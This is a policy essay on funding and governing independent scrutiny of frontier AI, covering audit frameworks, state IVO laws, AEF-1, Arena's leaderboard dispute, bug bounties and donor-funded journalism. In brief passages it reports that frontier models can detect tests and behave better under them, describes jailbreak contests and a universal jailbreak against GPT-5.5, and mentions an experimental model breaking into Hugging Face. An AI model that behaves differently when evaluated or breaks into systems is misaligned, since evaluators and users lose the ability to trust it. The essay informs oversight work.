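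Outside testing depends on the companies' goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that when a developer shows outsiders non-public information, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that it can influence what they test, when, and how much they publish. A report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says member companies carry out outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes safety claims for still resting entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they select. That overlooks government institutes and METR, though they too depend on the companies' consent.

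Testing done in spare time is unreliable in a different way, because volunteers pick tests that interest them or their readers, and nobody has a duty to check tedious things such as how securely a company stores its models. Small professional assessors are not much more reliable, because their funding is "brittle and unsustainable", according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

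Apollo Research (2026) warns that frontier models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly. A hobbyist who sees only a model's answers may be seeing its best behavior and have no way to tell. An auditor who can also examine the model's internals and training is more likely to catch this, but could still miss it.

### What an auditor would inspect

Miles Brundage, the lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, is a former policy chief at OpenAI who now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies, whose money METR would refuse.

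The paper proposes that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behavior, such as giving false medical information or pursuing the wrong goal; theft of models or user data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. For each, they would check an AI company's claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

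Suppose a company says its filters stop a model from helping with biological weapons. A volunteer can try to get past them. An auditor could also read the company's internal tests, including any left out of the system card, check that the company shipped the filters it tested, and ask staff whether anyone objected to the launch.

Audits would differ in how far a reader could rely on them, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

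- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice, in which outsiders run limited tests and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and has them examine the company as a whole. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the paper, explains that such an audit should reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between stated policy and actual behavior. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
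- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would work inside a company for years with full access to its information, and could rule out any serious deception.

No audit available today can therefore rule out that a determined company has fooled its auditor. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper recommends that each audit conclusion state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold.

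To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes requiring them to disclose their financial relationships and standardizing their contracts, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors" would accredit firms and could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees the accountants who audit US public companies.

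### AEF-1 and its loopholes

The closest thing to a working rulebook is AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. It includes a checklist and sets minimum conditions for calling a particular evaluation independent. The Forum is a network of twelve evaluation groups. One of them, the nonprofit Transluce, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

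According to Adan and colleagues' summary of those conditions, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally can see its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. It can help a reader judge METR's work, but it doesn't help a freelancer get access to a model.

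Other clauses bar the company under examination from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and require the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) praises the clause that excludes people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company.

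In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that these clauses leave large gaps. AEF-1's checklist asks whether staff on an evaluation work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time. He objects that this misses people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or hope to join it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was discussing a job there, yet METR could truthfully answer "No" to the checklist question. However, METR disclosed the job talks publicly, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures as his source.

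He also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not bar competitors from controlling them. OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and nothing public shows that it does. But if a company's rival controlled its auditor, the audit would be hard to trust, whatever the result.

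A look-back rule like that of *PNAS* would fix much of this, but a four-year ban would shrink an already small field, since many of the few people who can evaluate frontier models learned how at the companies. Requiring disclosure of past employment, and recusal for anyone negotiating a job, seems a better balance. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) already goes further than AEF-1 in one respect, as it includes a condition that evaluators placed inside companies have no other significant business with them.

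Disclosure does less to address a shared outlook. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces overlapping staff and donors among the Forum's members, many of which grew with money from the effective altruism movement. METR staff helped write AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). At least four of AEF-1's authors also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. New professions often begin with this kind of overlap because only the practitioners know the work, but it is still a good reason for someone else to write the final rules.

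### What the laws require

US lawmakers have taken up the idea of licensed auditors, which they call independent verification organizations (IVOs). A government licenses or designates these bodies to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the state laws and federal proposals as of October 2026. In their account, none gives reporters, academics or hobbyists a right of access to a model.

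| Measure | Status | Must anyone undergo an audit? | Effect on unlicensed testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; IVOs are to have their designation by 2028 | No | A small group could seek designation if it can show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; AI auditors must register by 2029 | No | No benefit, and a new duty for any who count as auditors |
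| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | No direct benefit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026; pilot with up to five IVOs | No, companies volunteer | No direct benefit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | No, it provides for a study | None |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | It outlines audits of frontier models twice a year | None; only IVOs would get immunity from lawsuits |
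| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026, since revised | Yes, if passed as introduced: very large frontier developers, every six months | No direct benefit |

Illinois is the only state in the table that will require audits, and only for catastrophic risks. Its auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law names no body to license them. California will designate IVOs but doesn't require anyone to hire one, so no state yet has both the mandatory audits and the licensed auditors in the proposal.

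Connecticut offers companies an incentive instead. Its Department of Consumer Protection will pick the IVOs, which will assess systems against state standards. A company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia's commission on technology and science has received a report from Virginia State University on whether IVOs would be useful. Its survey respondents favored IVOs mainly for uses in which harm would be severe or hard to reverse. They rated combining IVOs with other kinds of oversight at least as highly as using IVOs alone.

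Federal proposals keep changing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes three major bills, none of which had become law by 4 December. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER bill; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released; and the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would put government evaluators inside the companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would preserve stronger state laws, some of which the June draft would have overridden.

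Federal policy currently relies on a voluntary accord between the White House and leading developers. Kalkar and colleagues say that companies still choose and pay their own evaluators under the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would profit from stricter requirements for auditors.

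### Everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but think lawmakers are designing them for the wrong people. The measures mostly cover frontier companies and catastrophic risks. Far more people will encounter an AI system that rejects their job application or tutors their child badly than one that helps make a weapon. The paper cites a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Very few of the harms that reporters and academics document come near that threshold.

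They propose instead to evaluate a system where people use it. The same model might screen job applicants for one customer and draft emails for another, and only the screening may need an IVO. The finding would apply to that version in that setting, not to the developer's other products. This kind of evaluation also requires information from the developer, because the organization using a system often doesn't have it. When Michigan's auditor general investigated an algorithm at the state's unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside vendor for its data and failed to supply complete and timely records.

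One reply is that *Frontier AI Auditing* does cover false medical information and self-harm, so the narrowness lies in the laws rather than in auditing itself. Another is that a regime limited at first to a handful of large developers could start much sooner than one that tried to cover even a small fraction of the organizations that use AI. Kalkar and colleagues concede that there are few qualified evaluators and that nobody yet has criteria for certifying them. They also cite a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents said their organizations used AI. Kalkar and colleagues have some stake in the wider regime too, since several of them work for groups that evaluate AI in ordinary use.

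Sending auditors where volunteers can't go and leaving public products to everyone else also makes some sense. But this division leaves testing for the most common harms to the people with the least money and legal protection. Lawmakers who choose it should support those people as well, and none of the enacted laws in the table provides that support.

### Credibility without constraint

Some critics worry that a respected evaluator's name will make a company look safe without changing what it does. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a case from April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified.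 OpenAI released the model even though the institute had been unable to check that final version properly.

The institute has government backing and deep technical skill, which make it about as strong as an outside evaluator gets. Its testing evidently did some good, because OpenAI responded to the jailbreak. But the public still had to trust the company that the fix worked. A license would not have changed this unless it included the power to require a second test.

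Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure that would supply some of that power:

1. The IVO writes down its questions, methods and the evidence it needs before it starts testing.
2. If the company refuses to hand something over, it must offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision.
3. The company can dispute the findings or fix the problem, and the IVO then tests the fix.
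4. Anything unresolved stays on the record. If the IVO lacked the information to judge, it reports that as a finding, so a company can't pass by withholding evidence.

Even then, an IVO would supply evidence, and regulators or courts would decide what to do about it. An audit therefore constrains anyone only if those bodies have the authority to act and use it. Illinois has at least made the audit compulsory. Connecticut's approach is riskier because a company whose chatbot injures someone may be able to show the court a favorable verification. A lenient IVO could then leave the victim worse off than if there were no IVO.

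### What would happen to unlicensed testers

The laws so far are milder than licensing in fields such as medicine, where nobody may practice without permission. California will decide who may call itself a designated IVO, but a hobbyist who publishes jailbreaks will not need the title. AB 1405's registration duty could cause difficulty if officials read "AI auditor" broadly enough to include a freelancer whom a business pays to check its chatbot, though it would be strange to read the term as including a newspaper.

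Licensing could still crowd volunteers out indirectly. A company with a licensed auditor might close its researcher programs, or dismiss an awkward finding because the professionals had found nothing. Legal protection could also favor license holders. The Great American draft would shield IVOs from lawsuits except over willful misconduct, while a volunteer who published the same finding could still face the kind of suit that X brought against Media Matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbors for both good-faith research and audits, but on condition that auditors follow established best practice. Depending on who defines best practice, that could exclude hobbyists who have no documented method.

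Auditors will also hire the best volunteers. Those volunteers will then be paid for their work, but confidentiality rules will stop them from telling the public whatever they find, as they did before.

Financial auditing, the model for much of this, has not replaced reporters. EY approved the German payments company Wirecard's accounts for years as its auditor, while the *Financial Times* published evidence that some of the company's business was fake. EY did not refuse to sign the accounts until June 2020, and Wirecard then admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. This also supports the critics' fear, because until EY refused, Wirecard could answer the newspaper by pointing to its audited accounts.

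AI auditors would have even more reason to use outsiders' work. An auditor who follows a plan written in advance will tend to find only what the plan anticipated. Someone had to think of putting harmful requests to GPT-4 in Zulu before any professional could add that test to a checklist. Outsiders also examine models between audits. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's releases at about two months, so the lab would release roughly six models between annual Illinois audits.

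Less information would flow in the other direction. Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, the company and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the result and its limits, plus anonymous trends across many audits. A reporter could at least compare that statement with the product. If the two didn't match, the design offers one way for that finding to have official consequences, since the oversight body would review individual audits after "credible complaints". The paper does not say who may complain, and the rule would be much more useful to unlicensed testers if anyone could.

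## The case for letting readers, customers and prizes pay

People already pay for help choosing between AI models, and supporters of the market view argue that this money can sustain outside scrutiny without a government deciding who is qualified. A market can also start without the law and accrediting body that licensed audits require.

Suppose a business spends $1 million a year on a model that answers its customers' emails. If a test shows that a rival model does the job as well for $700,000, the business could pay $50,000 for the test and still save $250,000 in the first year. The evaluator can sell the same comparison to hundreds of other businesses, so no single customer can dictate the result. Evaluators also have a reason to test the models and tasks that people use, and anyone with a better test can compete with them.

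Customers can also punish dishonesty, because a ranking is worthless once they stop believing it. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) argues that accepting even a nine-figure payment for the top place would destroy the business of Arena, which runs the best-known public ranking of AI models. This is persuasive because investors now value Arena at $3.1 billion. If selling the top place carried a one-in-ten chance of exposure and ruin, the owners would expect to lose $310 million, so they should refuse any smaller bribe. The argument is weaker for small favors to big customers, which are harder to detect and easier to excuse.

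### Subscriptions

Subscriptions fit the market view best because the companies under examination pay nothing. 404 Media, which reported the suspension of Mark Russo's Google accounts, belongs to the four journalists who founded it in August 2023 after working together at Motherboard, Vice's technology site. They each put in $1,000 and reported a profit within about six months. A subscription costs $100 a year. At that price, an outlet with annual costs of $500,000 and no other income would need 5,000 subscribers.

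A person working alone needs far fewer paying readers. Substack, which hosts Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, keeps 10 percent of what readers pay, so 1,000 readers at $100 each leave the writer $90,000 before card fees. Substack passed 5 million paid subscriptions in March 2025, though most of these are unrelated to AI.

Subscribers usually pay for a writer or an outlet rather than for one finding, so income from popular stories can fund slow investigations that few people will read. Subscriptions are less likely to pay for someone to ask every new model the same 500 medical questions, because most readers would soon lose interest in the results.

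### Licensing deals

Large publishers can also sell AI companies the right to use their articles to train models or help them answer questions. In May 2024 News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI that its own *Wall Street Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. The *Journal* reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year.

These deals could pay for a lot of reporting on AI, but a publisher earns the same from its archive whether its reporters test chatbots every week or never do. A hobbyist with a few hundred posts has little to sell. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began letting some websites charge AI companies each time their software fetches a page, which might eventually help smaller publishers. But the fee is for the page, so a careful test that took a month earns no more than a short product announcement.

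Licensing also makes newsrooms depend on companies their reporters cover. OpenAI is a donor as well as a customer, and has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026).

### Bounties and prizes

A company that offers a bounty sets a price for a flaw and pays whoever finds it. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many forbidden questions. That summer OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to make GPT-5 answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry challenge with one jailbreak, and $10,000 for doing it with several. In March 2025 OpenAI had also raised its maximum bounty for conventional security flaws to $100,000.

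Few people who enter prize contests win anything. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a prototype of its filters. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and four winning entries shared $55,000. The prize money averaged about $15 per hour of work, but nearly 99 percent of the entrants got nothing.

Prize contests give companies cheap testing on a scale that no salaried team could match. In the spring of 2025, nearly 2,000 people entered a contest that Gray Swan ran with support from Britain's AI Security Institute. They made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while carrying out tasks, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

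Contests differ in what they let winners publish. OpenAI's biology bounty placed all prompts, answers and findings under a nondisclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for a working method when the subject is biological weapons, but the agreement also stopped participants from telling the public how hard the safeguards were to break. Gray Swan's organizers published their overall results in a paper, which reported that attackers could get most of the models to break most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for flaws in gpt-oss-20b and promised to publish a report and a dataset of the confirmed findings. Of the three, this arrangement is best for the public, and outsiders can check the results because the model has open weights.

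### Fees from model makers

Artificial Analysis publishes free comparisons of models' ability, speed and price. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, said on the podcast *Latent Space* in January 2026 that they sell research subscriptions to businesses and private tests to AI companies, and that nobody pays for a place on the public site. They also test models through accounts that don't carry the firm's name, in case a company gives known evaluators a better model than it gives everyone else. This inexpensive precaution protects the buyers of their research, who want to know what they will get as customers.

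Design Arena asks the public to compare designs made by different models. According to Sacra's *Design Arena*, it had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 and roughly ten employees. The public pays nothing, and most of its revenue comes from business customers. Leading AI companies buy private evaluations, data on user preferences, and launch-day benchmark results for their models.

The market argument assumes that people choosing between models will pay for honest comparisons, but much of the money comes from the companies that make the models. These companies also want accurate results, at least in private, because a flattering test won't help them find a weakness before a competitor does. They have much less reason to want those results made public. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to a Reuters report described in *AI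 labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

### How Arena turned votes into a business

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Because visitors write their own prompts, a developer can't simply train a model on a fixed list of questions and answers.

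Counting wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best explains all the votes together. If models A and B have scores S_A and S_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64 percent of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51 percent. Two models can be compared fairly without a direct matchup, provided that enough other models connect them and the votes are a representative sample.

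The project's leaders formed a company in April 2025. In September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyzes a model's performance using the community's votes. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June. Customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly.

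Arena, then called LMArena, raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Its only direct rival, Yupp, had shut down in March. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive, says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply human feedback for training models. This suggests that AI companies pay Arena both to evaluate their models and to help improve them.

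### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the ranking was fair. It combined records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, it also used about 5,800 comparisons collected from the site, including the models' statements about their own identity.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses that they began to investigate after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Cohere's interest is a reason to read the findings carefully, but it also supports the market view, because a competitor had the motive and the money to look for unfairness.

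The paper's main complaint is that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories, ten from Google, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will get lucky votes. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

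LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointed out that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so the gap could easily be chance. It also rejected the paper's simulation, which had suggested much larger gains. The paper's figures for these gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to assume. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived.

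A rough calculation supports LMArena, but only on the question of luck. After 3,000 votes, a score has a typical random error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score around 14 points too high. Companies usually enter versions that differ, however, so the winner may really be the one voters like best. The Decoder quotes LMArena's argument that helping models suit "millions of people's preferences" is a good thing. But a company with 27 attempts has a better chance of pleasing voters than an equally capable one with a single attempt, and pleasing voters is only part of what makes a model good.

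An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on Arena's leaderboard in April 2025, but the publicly released version later placed 32nd. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the experimental version "to optimize for human preference".

The other main finding is that companies whose models appear in more comparisons collect more of the public's prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. To test whether this mattered, they trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but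 did little for other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on the real leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the result still makes it likely that training on more Arena data gives a model some advantage there.

Part of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena said the paper put open models at 8.8 percent when the true figure was 40.9 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's. The two sides also disagreed about favoritism. LMArena said its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and any company could enter as many versions as it had room for. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some providers knew this. A rule open to every company still favors big ones if only they have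 dozens of versions to enter.

The paper recommended five changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of 30 April, shows how many it has made.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy a year later |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted; makers get the results privately and can withdraw a version during testing |
| Limit the number of private versions | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
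| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Partly; chances are usually equal, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena has also published its ranking code, and since July 2025 it has logged changes to its methods. If a company tested a model before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode.

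These changes are worthwhile, but Arena still allows private testing, which the model makers value most. The criticism didn't visibly hurt the business either. Arena's valuation has grown about fivefold since May 2025, the month after the paper appeared. Customers may have found Arena's reply convincing, or they may have wanted the data regardless. Either way, fear of losing them didn't make Arena publish every score.

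### Sponsorship and the sale of TBPN

Sponsors can pay a small outlet far more than its audience would. TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network) is a live, three-hour weekday talk show hosted by former startup founders John Coogan and Jordi Hays. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley's favourite tech talk show* (2026), it averaged around 70,000 viewers an episode, and its sponsors included the New York Stock Exchange and Google's Gemini division, whose products the show discussed.

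Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that TBPN expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and was profitable without outside investors. For 2026, Axios gives a goal of $15 million, while The Next Web, also citing the *Journal*, says TBPN was on course for more than $30 million.

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought the show TBPN. It didn't disclose the price, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* puts it at more than $100 million, at least 20 times the show's advertising revenue for 2025. The *Journal* reported that the advertising business would wind down. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, an arrangement that Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) still described in November.

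OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. In *OpenAI isn't just buying a podcast — it's buying influence*, Lehane told Gold and Stelter that the contract guarantees this. He also said the hosts would help OpenAI with marketing and communications, and Sam Altman called them "genius marketers", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Calls TBPN Hosts 'Genius Marketers,' Vows Editorial Independence*. It seems hard for the hosts to market OpenAI and also examine it independently.

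OpenAI has a reason to keep its promise. Lehane argued in Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) that TBPN will be more effective if people recognize it as independent. The historian Margaret O'Mara warned in Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) that viewers may take the show less seriously if it looks like a company organ. But Martin Peers of The Information called the promise "irrelevant", because TBPN had never done hard-hitting stories and was unlikely to start with ones about its owner.

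The evidence since then is thin. Columbia Journalism Review judges that the hosts' analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. That is weak evidence of interference, since Anthropic is a competitor and the show was friendly to the industry before the sale. A harder test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Hays commented that "anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions". A critic of OpenAI would probably have put it differently, and Hays might have too in 2025, but one remark can't represent hundreds of hours of television. A proper test would compare how the show treated OpenAI and its competitors before and after the sale. OpenAI has also used TBPN in its outreach to newsrooms, through an OpenAI Academy session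 called *On the air with AI*.

The sale exposes a gap in the market argument even if OpenAI keeps its word. The argument depends on owners protecting their reputation because they need it to earn future income, but they can also sell that reputation, and the highest bidder may be a company they cover. TBPN was a talk show, so the public lost little testing when it changed hands. A similar offer to a trusted evaluator would matter much more, and relying on customers for income doesn't prevent one.

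### Which findings have a buyer

Findings sell when they help the buyer choose a product or fix one. Businesses pay to learn which model is cheapest, fastest or best at writing code. AI companies pay to learn which version users prefer, and they pay bounties for reports of flaws that could embarrass them. Readers pay for news and explanation, and will also support some investigations.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards, which rank models by public vote, measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well the model performs in long tasks with serious consequences. A voter can quickly see which of two emails reads better, but may not notice that the more confident of two answers about a drug gives the wrong dose.

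Arena began to address this in October, when it released an alignment ranking that covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the early list, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). OpenAI is also an Arena customer. Nothing suggests that it bought its position, but a public list of what each company pays would make the ranking easier to trust. Still, a profitable business is giving away a kind of test that few individuals would buy, which supports the market view.

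Other findings have no obvious buyer. A job applicant rejected by an AI system didn't choose the system and may not know it exists. The employer who chose it may prefer not to pay for evidence that it discriminates. Speakers of a small language may badly need a safety test but be too few to pay for one. Repeating an old test to check that a fix still works is useful but dull, and so is reporting that a test found nothing wrong. No single customer has much reason to pay for an investigation into whether a company could lose control of a model inside its own offices.

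Legal liability can create buyers for AI testing. A hospital that patients could sue over a chatbot's advice has good reason to pay someone to test that advice. But the hospital needs the results only for itself, and if it keeps them private, patients elsewhere will go on using the same chatbot without knowing what the tests found.

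## The case for paying through donors, levies and public budgets

Some useful findings have no obvious buyer, so supporters of grants, levies and public budgets want to fund outside scrutiny as a public good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes this argument for AI benchmarks. It proposes that governments fund them as they fund the measurement standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that the law protect testers from the companies whose models they test.

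A grant can pay for work that no customer would buy, but somebody has to decide who gets the money. At present a private donor usually decides, and many of these donors have strong views about AI.

### Donors who pay for reporting

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, trains reporters for three months, then places them for nine months in newsrooms such as CBS News and *TIME*. According to its *Fellowship*, salaries range from $75,000 to $135,000. Tarbell pays them, so the newsroom gets a full-time AI reporter at little cost.

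In October 2026 Tarbell also began making large grants to newsrooms, having pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Its grants over the previous four years totaled only about $400,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*), though that figure evidently leaves out the fellows' salaries. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000.

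The first grant, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a free video show that NPR (2026), the US public radio network, announced in September. Its hosts, Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, previously made the podcast *Hard Fork*. NPR's Power and Influence team will get another $250,000 to cover AI's connections with politics and money. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists Tarbell's other priorities, including investigations of frontier companies, AI incidents, developments in China and the effect on jobs. The list doesn't include testing models, though a reporter covering incidents might well test some.

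Most of Tarbell's own money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in funding since 2022, 89 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. Another 8 percent came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and about 1 percent from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI. Several of these donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI among the greatest threats to humanity.

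Abu-Fadel reports that Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, describes two firewalls. One keeps donors out of Tarbell's work, and the other keeps Tarbell out of the work of the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell also names everyone who gives it more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

The Pulitzer Center, another nonprofit that pays for reporting, has a very different outlook. It complains in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* that technology companies are "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction. Its nine fellows for 2026–27 will instead investigate data centers, surveillance and the models that governments use to make decisions. Each gets up to $25,000 over ten months, so all nine will cost at most $225,000, less than half of the grant to *Machine Gods*. The money comes from the MacArthur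 and Ford foundations, Omidyar Network and others.

These donors also have opinions, but they differ from those of Tarbell's donors. I find that more reassuring than any firewall, because a subject that one group neglects may interest the other.

Donors can also pay journalists to run tests. In early 2024, Proof News, a small newsroom that specializes in data, and a group of election officials and other experts put voters' questions to five leading models and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Probably no customer would have paid for that test. Proof News' *Donors* lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Omidyar Network and DuckDuckGo, a search company that offers its users AI chatbots.

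### What OpenAI's grants to newsrooms buy

OpenAI also funds local journalism. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local news, $5 million and up to $5 million in software credits so that local newsrooms could experiment with AI. The Philadelphia-based Lenfest Institute used money from OpenAI and Microsoft to place AI specialists at metropolitan news organizations, where they build tools and look for new revenue. In 2025 OpenAI paid for Axios to start local newsletters in four more cities. These programs may be good for local news, but none of them exists to examine AI models.

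Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica and has consulted for the American Journalism Project and Lenfest, doesn't think newsrooms should refuse corporate gifts. He wants them to tell readers when an AI company is the original source of the money, even if it came through an intermediary, and to put a matching effort into holding these companies to account. He also expects the gifts to stop eventually, as Facebook's did.

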